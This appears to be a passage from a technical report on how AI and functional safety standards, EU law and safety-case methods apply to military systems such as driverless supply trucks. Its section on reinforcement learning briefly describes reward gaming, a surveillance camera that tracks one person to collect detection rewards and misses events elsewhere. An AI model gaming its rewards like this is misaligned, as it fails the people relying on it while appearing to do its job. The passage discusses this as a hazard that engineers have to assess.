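v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time, b the braking rate and d the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser scanner. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a truck at 10 metres per second needs 17.5 metres to stop. If the scanner finds an obstacle 6 metres away, the cap falls to about 5.2 metres per second. The truck will not exceed the cap, whatever speed the network requests. A good supervisor also allows for momentum, because the truck cannot stop the moment it crosses a limit. If the limits are very tight, though, the limiter determines how the truck behaves and the network adds little.

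The remaining approach is to have several networks vote. If two detectors each miss one person in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. If the second detector also misses one in ten of the people the first misses, the rate rises to one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Two networks trained on the same pictures can easily make the same errors, so TR 5469 recommends varying the teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors.

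Supervision by a conventional function is probably the report's most useful idea for military vehicles, since engineers can verify the supervisor with established methods. It works best when somebody can define a safe state. Stopping makes a truck safe in a port but may get its passengers killed in an ambush. A supervisor for a loitering munition could enforce a boundary and a time limit, but simple code could not determine whether a radar belongs to the enemy or has a school beside it.

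### TS 22440: from information to requirements

TR 5469 is a Technical Report, so no supplier can conform to it. SC 42 and IEC subcommittee 65A are turning its subject matter into ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to the proposal in BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the new document is needed because existing general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI in these systems. ISO/PAS 8800, a separate document for road vehicles, has already drawn on TR 5469.

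Part 1 will contain requirements on the processes, methods and architectures for the same three uses of AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a project notice from the German standards body, part 1 is meant for use with functional safety standards. The failure limits would therefore still come from IEC 61508 or an industry's own version of it. Unlike TR 5469, part 1 will give auditors requirements to check. Part 2 should help engineers interpret those requirements, and part 3 should give them worked cases to compare with their own.

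The committee first planned a single document but deleted that project on 6 May 2024, according to the Serbian standards body's record (ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* (2024)). Part 1 started as a new project the same day (Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* (2024)). Part 3 had reached the committee draft stage by 2026, and comments closed on 11 April (ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026)). On 30 June, a consultancy with an engineer in the drafting group was still presenting a draft and warning that it could change, according to the notice for Reynolds & Moore's *ISO IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026). As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any part has been published since, so a defence buyer should treat all three as drafts until ISO or IEC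 lists a published edition.

Another project may go further and set numerical limits. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a report by a Chinese state outlet, describes a planned international standard on AI safety in cars, led jointly by Chinese and American experts. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving must fail no more than once in 10,000 operating hours and that the standard should divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. This limit is ten times looser than the weakest hourly limit for SIL 1. The two figures may cover different events, however, because IEC 61508 counts only dangerous failures of a safety function.

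### Standards that supply particular evidence

TR 5469 sets out four questions about the data for a safety-related model. Do the data include every dangerous scenario that the hazard analysis identified? Do they cover the reasonable variations of each one? Are there enough data, and are they diverse enough? Do the results stay stable when the input changes in ways that should not matter? Other SC 42 documents help answer these questions or deal with quality, control and testing more broadly. Ullrich and colleagues list most of the editions below.

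| Document | Subject | What a team using it produces |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021 and 24029-2:2023 | Robustness of neural networks | Test results or proofs for a stated range of inputs |
| ISO/IEC 5259 series, from 2024 | Data quality | Data requirements, measurements and records of corrections |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 | Controllability | A description of how people or other systems take control, with tests of it |
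| ISO/IEC 25059:2023 | Quality characteristics | A list of the qualities that matter for the system, as a basis for measuring them |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11:2020 | Methods for testing AI | Nothing mandatory, but its methods yield test cases and results |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | Test plans, analyses and results |
| ISO/IEC TS 17847, a draft in 2025 | Verification and validation | An analysis of which checks suit the system |
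| ISO/IEC 42105, a draft in 2024 | Human oversight | An oversight plan, based on guidance |

None of these documents sets a general pass mark. The team, its customer or a regulator has to decide what error rate, label quality or takeover time is acceptable.

### Robustness of neural networks

TR 24029-1 classes methods for assessing robustness as statistical, formal or empirical. A statistical assessment runs the network on a sample of inputs. If a detector misses the person in 40 of 2,000 foggy pictures, its miss rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.7%. The result holds only for fog like that in the sample. An empirical assessment relies on field trials, benchmarks or expert judgement. Driving the truck through real fog can reveal a problem that nobody thought to put in a data set, but such trials are expensive and hard to repeat exactly.

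A formal assessment proves something about every input in a defined set. Local robustness means that the network gives the same answer for every input close enough to a chosen one. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε, the condition is:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For example, x may be a picture of a person and ε a change of up to two brightness levels in any pixel. Each pixel can then take five values, so even a picture of 100 pixels has 5¹⁰⁰ variants, about 8 × 10⁶⁹. A proof can cover all of these variants, which are too many to test one by one.

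For example, suppose a toy detector has two inputs, a and b, and reports a person whenever the score 3a − 2b is above zero. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the score is 1.0. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 0.5, at a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so the detector still reports a person. If each can change by up to 0.2, the lowest score is exactly zero. The result is therefore robust to any change smaller than 0.2, which is called the maximum safe radius. For a real network, software has to calculate bounds on the score through many layers. The bounds become looser along the way, so the software may fail to prove robustness even when the network is robust.

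ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to choose and use formal methods. It covers stability, which is the property in the formula, as well as how strongly the output varies, which inputs influence it and which outputs the network can reach. The team has to state the property and the range of inputs, then report whether the proof succeeded. The standard does not prescribe a value for ε or the share of test pictures that must pass.

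Such a proof is stronger evidence than testing any sample of pictures, but only within the range it covers. A person who turns sideways or puts on a camouflage cape may change the picture by far more than ε. The proof also assumes that the network classified the original picture correctly. A network that mistakes a soldier for a bush is still robust if it makes the same mistake throughout the range. TR 5469 notes that such guarantees are still hard to obtain for large networks.

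### Data quality

Part 1 of the 5259 series introduces the concepts of data quality. Part 2 defines measures, including accuracy, completeness, balance and how well the data represent the conditions of use. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, part 4 covers processes such as labelling, and part 5 covers governance. A team applying the series specifies the data it needs, measures the data it has and corrects the shortcomings.

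Many of the measures are simple ratios, and a high overall ratio can hide a serious gap. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 pictures have the right label, an accuracy of 98%. If the 200 errors all occur among 250 pictures of people in camouflage, 80% of the labels for that group are wrong. The series lets a team measure the group separately, but a team that has not considered people in camouflage will not know to do this, or notice if they are missing from the data. This is why TR 5469 ties the data to the hazard analysis.

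### Quality and control

ISO/IEC 25059 adapts an older model of software quality to AI. It adds characteristics such as robustness, transparency, adaptability and intervenability (an operator's ability to step in soon enough to prevent harm). ISO/IEC TS 25058 gives guidance on evaluating them. A project list from the Bureau of Indian Standards shows that SC 42 had begun a second edition of 25059 by about late 2024. The model is mainly useful for checking a contract, because it shows a buyer who has specified only accuracy what else to specify. It does not determine how to trade one quality against another.

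ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers control in more detail. The team has to work out which states the system can be in, how a controller can observe them, and how control passes from the AI to a person or another machine and back. It must also plan for uncertainty during the transfer, and verify and validate the whole arrangement. For a supply truck, the team would need to plan for the radio link dropping just as a remote driver takes over.

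The time it takes to transfer control is critical. A truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 30 metres while a remote driver spends three seconds working out what is happening. TS 8200 gives a team reason to measure this delay but sets no limit on it. There may be no time to transfer control of a munition in its final dive, in which case the evidence has to show that control was adequate before the dive began.

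### Testing, verification and oversight

TR 29119-11 collects methods for testing AI when the tester cannot easily tell whether an answer is right. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. If a detector finds a pedestrian in a picture, it should still find one after the tester darkens the picture slightly, and checking this does not require a labelled picture. Back-to-back testing compares the system with another version, but it is weak when both versions have learned from the same data, because both may give the same wrong answer.

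Combinatorial testing makes a large number of possible conditions manageable. If the truck's tests vary the weather, light, road surface, and a person's clothing and posture, with four options for each, there are 1,024 combinations. A well-chosen set of 16 tests can cover every pair of options, such as rain with dusk, but only a quarter of the combinations of three. These tests could easily miss a failure that occurs only with rain, dusk and a person lying down. TR 5469 therefore suggests stricter coverage for more serious risks, but it does not fix the level for any SIL.

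The ISO/IEC 42119 series extends the older 29119 software testing standards to AI. It includes parts on general testing, verification and validation, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave. TS 17847 was a separate project on verification and validation, but part 3 of the series, which has the same title, now seems to cover that subject. These documents can make testing more systematic and a supplier's records easier to compare, but the buyer still has to decide how many failures to accept.

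ISO/IEC 42105 concerns human oversight. In late 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards listed it as being at an early stage, and it is titled as guidance only. A team could use it to plan who watches a system, what they see and when they may intervene. For the program that marks tanks on a map, such a plan matters more than a safety integrity level (SIL). But the plan is weak evidence unless somebody has tested whether officers under time pressure notice wrong marks.

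### Reinforcement learning and generative models

Most of these documents are better suited to networks that classify pictures than to networks that act or write. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. TR 5469 points out that trying actions can be dangerous and that the system may find a way to collect rewards without doing its job. Its example is a surveillance camera that is rewarded for detecting people, so it follows one person and misses events elsewhere. A separate system could check whether the rewards are deserved.

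Testers often have no set of correct outputs against which to check a system trained in this way. TR 5469 suggests comparing the system with a well-tested alternative or redesigning the equipment so that safety no longer depends on the system, which would move the AI to usage level C. The formula for local robustness is of limited help because it applies to one input at a time. A truck's steering changes what its camera records next, so a series of small errors can end in a collision even if the network is robust at each step.

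Generative models fit even less well. TR 5469 discusses generative networks mainly as tools for producing test data or resisting attacks, not as systems that plan operations or write advice. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a small change in an image's brightness, since changing one word can turn "hold fire" into "open fire". The general parts of 25059 and TS 8200 can still apply, and the 42119 series includes work on systems that generate text. The planned TS 22440 is meant to cover all types of AI unless it states otherwise, although the details in its scope concern machine learning in general.

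For agents built on language models, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measuring whole sequences of actions. Its measures include how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation before acting and whether a person can interrupt it. The results could be used in a safety analysis, although the framework is not a functional safety standard. Suppose an agent takes an unsafe action in three of every 1,000 tasks and completes ten tasks an hour. Even if only one unsafe action in 100 is dangerous, the agent has 0.0003 dangerous failures an hour, 30 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

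## Whether the standards' scopes and the laws behind them cover military use

If a maker of driverless trucks tells an army that ISO/IEC 42001 is "applicable" to its trucks, it could mean that the text of the standard permits this use, that a law or contract requires it, or that following the standard would produce sound evidence about the trucks. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an army may be free to use a standard that no law requires, and a contract can require one that produces poor evidence about the trucks in combat. Permission is the easiest to check, because every ISO and IEC standard has a scope clause that states what it covers.

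### What SC 42's scope clauses permit

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to "any organization, regardless of size, type and nature", that supplies or uses products or services with AI in them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical national edition, has an annex that lists defence as an example sector, along with health and transport. The annex is informative, so it adds no requirements, but it strongly suggests that the drafters accepted military users.

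The definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 also suit armed forces. An organisation can be a company or an authority, public or private, or only part of one, in which case "top management" means the people who run that part. A single supply regiment could therefore set up its own management system, with its commander as top management. The same annex advises organisations to manage safety for the whole system rather than separately for the AI, and calls it essential to combine 42001 with the management standards of their sector. It gives examples of such standards for food and medical devices but none for defence, so the regiment would have to identify the relevant ones itself.

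ISO/IEC 23894 does not mention military use. Under its scope, any organisation can adapt the guidance to its context, which would include an army in wartime.

TR 5469 does not mention military use either. Its scope clause lists the three uses of AI in and around safety functions and names no sector. In TR 5469, the equipment that a safety function protects can be for manufacturing, transport, medicine "or other activities", which is broad enough to include a military truck and probably a munition. The program that marks tanks on a map is outside TR 5469 because it has no safety function, not because it is military.

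The planned scope of TS 22440, as DIN gives it, is much the same. But part 1 relies on other functional safety standards for its failure limits, and one of those could exclude military use. If a maker of military robots paired TS 22440 with a robot standard that excludes them, it would have to find those limits elsewhere. According to BSI, a proposal for the TS 22440 series includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That puts the subject within the scope, though an army would want far more than general considerations.

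### Robot standards that exclude military use

ISO defines the scope of its robotics committee, TC 299, as robotics "excluding toys and military applications", whereas it lists no exclusions for the AI committee, SC 42. TC 299's standard for robots that help people in daily life, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), does not apply to "military or public force application robots". It also excludes flying robots, water-borne robots and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h, so an army's drones and many of its uncrewed vehicles would fall outside it even without the military exclusion.

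The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is still current. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached its final draft and extends to commercial robots. The version that countries voted on in 2024, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), kept the military exclusion in its German scope text. TC 299 could still drop the exclusion before publication, but the committee's remit makes that unlikely. According to ISO, a separate working draft on safety requirements common to service and industrial robots also excludes "defence and military".

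One likely reason is that TC 299 wrote the 2024 draft partly to support EU machinery law, and the Machinery Directive excludes weapons and machinery specially designed for military or police purposes.

The exclusion stops a manufacturer from claiming that a military robot conforms to ISO 13482, but an army can still use the standard's content. A note in the 2014 edition, which the standards catalogue GlobalSpec reproduces, suggests that the safety principles can be useful for the robots the standard excludes. A defence contract could, for example, require a robot to meet the clauses on braking without describing it as conforming to the standard.

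The 2024 draft covers a robot with several intended uses if at least one of them is within the scope. Suppose a firm designs a slow delivery robot for both city hospitals and army field hospitals. Its use in the city hospitals brings the robot under the standard, but the scope clause does not settle whether a claim of conformity would also cover its use in the field hospitals.

| Document | What it covers | Military use |
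|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Permitted, with defence named as an example |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | AI risk in any organisation | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | AI in and around safety functions | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, in draft | The same uses of AI | Not mentioned in the planned scope |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | Excluded |
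| ISO 13482, second edition, in draft | Service robots | Excluded in the 2024 draft |

ISO committees evidently exclude military use explicitly when they want to, so the lack of an exclusion in 23894, TR 5469 and the plans for TS 22440 is best read as permission, though it does not show that the drafters considered combat. ISO/IEC TR 24030, SC 42's collection of AI use cases, might better indicate what they had in mind, but it is unclear whether the current edition contains a defence case. As a Technical Report, it also could not change the scope of another document.

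### Why permission binds nobody

The scope clause of ISO/IEC 42001 describes what the standard is for. It refers to "any organization", but it does not require any organisation to comply, because the standard is voluntary.

The foreword to the European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 obliged the national standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt the standard and withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it. This adoption does not require anyone else, such as a French tank manufacturer or the French army, to follow the standard.

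Obligations on a military system must come from a body with the authority to impose them, such as a parliament through statute or a defence ministry through its own rules or a purchase contract. The main European instruments of civil AI law exclude defence, so they do not create such obligations.

### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether or not the system has been modified and whatever type of organisation is involved, so a private contractor that flies surveillance drones for an army is exempt for that work.

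The exemption depends on the AI system's purpose, so a defence ministry is not exempt as an institution. If it used AI to rank applicants for civilian jobs in its canteens, it would struggle to argue that the purpose was exclusively military. The Act classes recruitment AI as high-risk, the category with most of the duties on risk management, data, records and human oversight.

Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the exemption on two reasons: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital also covers systems with both military and civil uses. Recitals guide the courts but do not create duties, so the answers below are the likely reading of Article 2(3), not separate rules.

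| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A firm sells a loitering munition only to armed forces | No |
| A firm markets the same driverless truck to ports and armies | Yes, and the firm must make the truck comply, but an army's military use of it stays outside the Act |
| An army buys a port truck and adapts it for supply runs | Not to the army's use |
| An army lends its map program to a civil agency for flood relief | Yes, for the relief work, and the agency must make sure that the program complies |

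An army that buys a dual-use truck may therefore benefit from the Act even though the Act does not protect it. If the truck is high-risk under the Act, the manufacturer has to keep technical documentation and manage risks for its civil customers, and the army can ask to see the results. Under the guidance in 42001 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), a supplier should also tell its customers the conditions in which a system is valid. A port truck's system, for example, might be valid only on paved ground with working satellite navigation.

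The manufacturer can avoid the Act by building a separate military version and selling it only to armed forces. This saves the cost of compliance, but the army then gets only the documentation its contract requires. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by ministry officials, researchers and defence firms, covers compliance with both civil and defence rules.

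### The effect on harmonised standards

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to European standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write them, then publishes references in the EU's Official Journal to those it accepts. Under Article 40, a high-risk system that meets such a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard remains voluntary, because the provider can show compliance in another way, but most firms are likely to prefer the presumption.

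This incentive disappears for a purely military system. The provider has no duties under the Act, so it needs no presumption of compliance, and civil regulators have no power under the Act to check the system. An army can still write a harmonised standard into a contract. The supplier would then owe compliance to the army under contract law, and the army, not a regulator, would deal with any breach, with no fine under the Act.

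The exemption probably also affects what the standards contain. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including against inputs designed to mislead a model, so standards that support it should be of some use to armed forces. But their drafters are writing for banks, hospitals and machine builders. They have little reason to consider an opponent with jamming equipment and artillery, and no reason to cover when a machine may lawfully use force.

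### The Council of Europe's convention and civil aviation

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires states that join to have measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A state could meet part of this duty by pointing organisations to standards such as ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment.

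Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law. The defence exclusion reflects the Council's founding statute of 1949, which puts national defence outside the organisation's work, so it is not a judgement that military AI is safe or needs no rules. The exclusion means a state can ratify the convention without requiring any impact assessment of a targeting system.

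Aviation law made a similar distinction long before AI. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of international civil aviation law, does not apply to state aircraft, which include those used in military, customs and police services. States must still have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for state aircraft. EU aviation law also excludes aircraft while they are doing military work for a member state, though the state can choose to apply some of the civil rules to them. The same uncrewed cargo aircraft may therefore need civil approval to carry parcels between islands but not to carry ammunition to a forward position.

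Three Airbus engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, explain in *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* that machine learning guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, does not bind military aircraft, whose airworthiness is a national matter. National authorities often adapt civil aviation standards, and a European forum has drawn up common military criteria that refer to both civil and military standards, so a civil AI standard could still be applied to a fighter aircraft. But de Cacqueray and colleagues warn that EASA's AI specifications may not be enough for military use, and that new military standards may have to cover robustness in combat, mission demands and ethics.

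## How the standards fit into a safety case

Civil AI law does not cover most military systems, but an army still has to decide whether a particular truck or munition is safe enough to use. It can set out the evidence for that decision in a safety case, including any evidence from applying the ISO and IEC standards. Safety cases fall under a standard of their own, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, which covers assurance cases for any property of any system. The JTC 1 subcommittee on software and systems engineering developed it, not SC 42.

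### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 requires

The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), had separate headings for claims, arguments, evidence, justifications and assumptions. For a driverless supply truck, a claim might be that the truck stops before it reaches a person 25 metres ahead. The evidence might be a report of braking tests. The argument explains how the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports the claim. A justification explains why the author chose a particular claim or way of reasoning. An assumption is something the author accepts without proof, for example that the tyres are in good condition.

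The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), divides a case into three parts: the top-level claim and the argument for it, the evidence, and a report that introduces the case to readers. Assumptions can apply to the whole case or to a single piece of evidence. Justifications no longer have their own heading.

Each piece of evidence must have four parts. For the braking tests, these are the report, the conditions it applies to (say, dry asphalt and a load of up to five tonnes), its uncertainty and its assumptions. Uncertainty covers the credibility of the source as well as the accuracy of the measurements, so the evidence should include the fact that the manufacturer tested its own brakes. This four-part requirement is probably the most useful part of the standard for an army, because the conditions are easily lost when somebody copies a civil test result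 into a military file.

The standard defines an assurance case as offering a "convincing and sound argument". In logic, an argument is sound only if its premises are true and its conclusion necessarily follows from them. Hardly any argument about a truck on a public road could meet that test. Elsewhere, ISO/IEC/IEEE are more realistic and ask authors to claim only as much confidence as their argument supports.

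Under 15026-2, an author can leave a placeholder for a missing argument, but the case is incomplete until an argument replaces it. The author must maintain the case when the system, its use or its surroundings change. However, the standard sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. A weak argument for a false claim can have every field filled in correctly, so conformity only shows that a reviewer can find the reasoning.

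### Drawing the argument

Authors can write a safety case as plain text, but many draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, defines six main symbols.

| Element | Shape | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The truck stops for people in its path |
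| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue over each way in which the truck could hit somebody |
| Solution (a reference to evidence) | Circle | Report of braking tests |
| Context | Box with rounded ends | List of approved roads |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Nobody interferes with the sensors |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the team argues hazard by hazard |

Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to its context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

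An assumption attached to a goal applies to the whole argument beneath it. If the top goal assumes that nobody interferes with the sensors, and somebody does, every claim below it is in doubt. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

SCSC warn that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram helps people see what to question. One of their example diagrams gives a main protection system SIL 4 and a back-up SIL 2, and a reader could reasonably ask why those levels suit the hazards. That gap would be easier to miss in a long text.

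### AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components

GSN and 15026-2 can hold an argument about anything, so neither tells an engineer what to argue about a neural network. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for this at York. It provides GSN patterns with blanks, and the team fills these in with its own requirements and results. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages, which run alongside development. For the truck's person detector, they would look like this:

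1. **Scope.** The team starts from the safety requirements for the whole truck and works out what the detector contributes. A missed person matters more if nothing else can trigger the brakes.
2. **Requirements.** It turns "stop for people" into requirements that it can test a model against, such as detecting 999 of 1,000 people at 40 metres, including people who are crouching or partly hidden.
3. **Data.** It specifies the data for training and testing, then shows that they are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
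4. **Learning.** It trains the model and shows that the result meets the requirements from stage 2.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on data that the developers did not use, with realistic but difficult cases.
6. **Deployment.** It shows that the results still hold on the truck's own cameras and computer.

If verification shows that the detector misses crouching people at dusk, the team may have to tighten the requirements, collect more pictures and retrain the detector.

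The scoping stage matters because context determines whether a model's error is dangerous. Paterson and colleagues describe a detector that recognises a road sign correctly but puts it in the wrong place. A car on a motorway might then stop for a sign meant only for vehicles taking the exit. A test that scored only the type of sign would mark the detection as correct.

Engineers have used AMLAS on satellites that detect wildfires and on software that advises doctors. According to McDermid and colleagues, a team that included none of AMLAS's developers also applied it to a system that brakes in an emergency to avoid hitting pedestrians, which is close to the truck's task. But McDermid and colleagues admit that AMLAS is imprecise about how much evidence a safety case needs. It also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, not on large language models.

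AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole system in eight phases. It adds the search for hazardous scenarios, the plan for keeping the vehicle safe when something fails, and the vehicle's behavior outside its intended conditions.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, states in its introduction that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk. Instead, it sets out principles for each project to build its own assurance argument. If a committee with decades of experience of car safety could not write a sufficient checklist for cars, an army should not expect to find one for off-road vehicles.

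The clause on assurance arguments covers their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the finished argument. An annex gives an example structure. The document also covers re-evaluating the argument periodically while vehicles are in use, and repeating validation and approval after retraining.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which are applied to the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a camera that stops sending pictures. ISO 21448 deals with equipment that works as designed but is not good enough, such as an undamaged camera that cannot pick out a person in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both approaches to AI. Many of a detector's most worrying errors are the kind ISO 21448 covers.

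### A safety case for the supply truck

Suppose an army wants an uncrewed truck to carry supplies between two depots on public roads in peacetime. Cameras feed a neural network that detects people and triggers the brakes. A laser scanner with conventional software works as an independent monitor and can also trigger the brakes. A remote driver watches and can take over.

The top claim could be that the risk of hitting a person is tolerable when the truck drives on the approved roads in the approved conditions. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, part of the British Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, advises against claiming only that a system is "acceptably safe" without saying how people will operate it.

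According to Adler and Klaes, a supplier makes claims about a component, a manufacturer about the intended use of the machine, and an operator about its actual use. Their safety cases can fit together. For example, the detector's supplier might guarantee its performance provided that the camera image is sharp. The manufacturer then has to show that the truck keeps its lenses clean, and the army has to show that its depots refill the washer fluid.

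The army's case needs at least the ten claims below.

| Claim | Standard that helps | Evidence the army needs |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the ways in which the truck could hit a person | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, IEC 61508 | A hazard analysis for these roads |
| The data represent the people and conditions on these roads | ISO/IEC 5259 series | Measured coverage of each dangerous scenario |
| The detector still finds people when the image is disturbed | ISO/IEC 24029 series | Test results, and proofs where possible |
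| The scanner and brakes stop the truck if the detector misses someone | IEC 61508, ISO 26262 | Failure rates and braking tests |
| The remote driver can take control in time | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Timed trials with real drivers |
| The organisations involved are competent | ISO/IEC 42001 | Audit results and the statement of applicability |
| The detector and scanner rarely fail for the same reason | None sets a figure for causes such as fog | Records of what the scanner did each time the detector missed someone |
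| The assumptions about the roads are true | None | Road surveys and traffic counts |
| The remaining risk is tolerable | None sets the limit | A decision by a named authority, with reasons |
| Together, these claims are enough for the top claim | None | Independent review of the argument |

Even where a standard helps, it does not prove the claim. ISO 26262 can guide a search for hazards, but it cannot show that the team found them all. Adler and Klaes give the example of mobile robots in an open work yard. If the engineers overlook a type of moving object, such as a bicycle, the robots' evasive manoeuvres may be wrong for it. On the truck's route, the overlooked object might be a child on a sledge.

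The four claims without a standard also depend most on where and why the army uses the truck. A manufacturer could supply most of the evidence for the other claims and sell it with the vehicle, but the army has to do much of the remaining work itself.

### How often both safeguards fail

Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000, and the monitor fails to stop the truck one time in 100. These figures are illustrative, but the detector's error rate is at the low end of the range that Adler and Klaes gave in 2022 for typical classification models, which ran from one in 10 to one in 1,000.

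If the two failures are independent, the chance that both happen is:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that 5% of the detector's misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as thick fog. In those cases the monitor always fails. In the other 95% it fails one time in 100, as before:

0.001 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0000595, or about 1 in 17,000

The shared causes make the combined failure about six times as likely. For a fleet that has 60,000 encounters a year with people in its path, this raises the rate from one failure to stop about every 20 months to three or four a year.

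About 84% of the combined failures now come from common causes, so making the monitor more reliable hardly helps. Making its independent failures ten times rarer improves the result only to about 1 in 20,000, while halving the share of common causes improves it to about 1 in 29,000. A different type of sensor, or a rule against driving in fog, would therefore reduce combined failures more than a more reliable version of the same scanner.

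The 5% is also the hardest number to support. IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating shared causes of hardware failure, but fog can defeat two sensors without any hardware failing. Even if the monitor caught every miss during trials, the team would need 59 misses to be 95% confident that the monitor fails on fewer than 5% of misses. At one miss per 1,000 people, collecting 59 would take about 59,000 encounters. The team could provoke misses by testing in bad conditions, but it would have to show that those misses resemble the ones on ordinary days.

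### Assumptions about the road

The argument for the truck rests on assumptions about its environment, which the case should list:

- The truck drives only on roads that the army has surveyed.
- Light, rain and fog stay within the limits of the tests.
- The road surface gives the grip that the braking calculation assumes.
- People dress and move much like those in the test data, and nobody hides from the truck.
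- Nobody jams, dazzles or tampers with its sensors, navigation or radio link.
- People enter its path no more often than the traffic counts suggest.
- A stationary truck is a smaller danger than a moving one.

An army can check some of these assumptions before each journey, for instance by looking at the weather forecast, but others need continuous checks. If safety depends on a certain level of grip, the truck should be able to detect ice and slow down. The assumption about interference, by contrast, holds on a civil road mostly because few people have a reason to attack a supply truck. Near a front line, several of these assumptions would fail at the same time.

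ASEMS advises teams to replace early assumptions with evidence as a project goes on. For instance, a year of records could replace a guess about how often people step into the road. But the records would come from one year on certain roads, so the team would still have to make the smaller assumption that next year will be similar.

### Evidence about process and evidence about the product

Evidence can be about the process people followed, such as an audit of how a supplier manages its data, or about the product they built, such as the number of people a detector missed in a trial. ASEMS ranks the kinds of argument that can link evidence to a claim. Formal proofs and repeatable measurements come first, then statistical estimates and then independent review. Arguments from a team's process or the competence of its staff come last.

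That ranking explains why conformity alone cannot support the top claim. The supplier could conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the 5259 series, 24029-2 and TS 8200 with a detector that misses one person in 50, because none of these documents sets a maximum miss rate. With that detector, the same monitor and the same share of common causes, the truck would fail to stop for about one person in 840.

Adler and Klaes find a related weakness in functional safety standards, which do not state how effective their measures against software faults have to be or define a way to find out. Engineers know from long experience which measures work for ordinary software. They do not have the same experience with neural networks, so if a column for neural networks were added, nobody could show that the new measures were as effective as the old ones.

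Process evidence is still useful, mainly because it gives a reader reasons to believe the product evidence. A report of 59,000 encounters is weak evidence if the testers left out the ones that went badly, and an audit of the test team makes that less likely. GSN lets the writer attach a separate confidence argument to a particular link or piece of evidence. SCSC's example is a confidence argument about the design documents for an insulin pump. It considers whether a word-processing fault could have corrupted the documents, whether the team used the right version, and why tests of the pump would probably reveal an error. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate fits well in this kind of argument.

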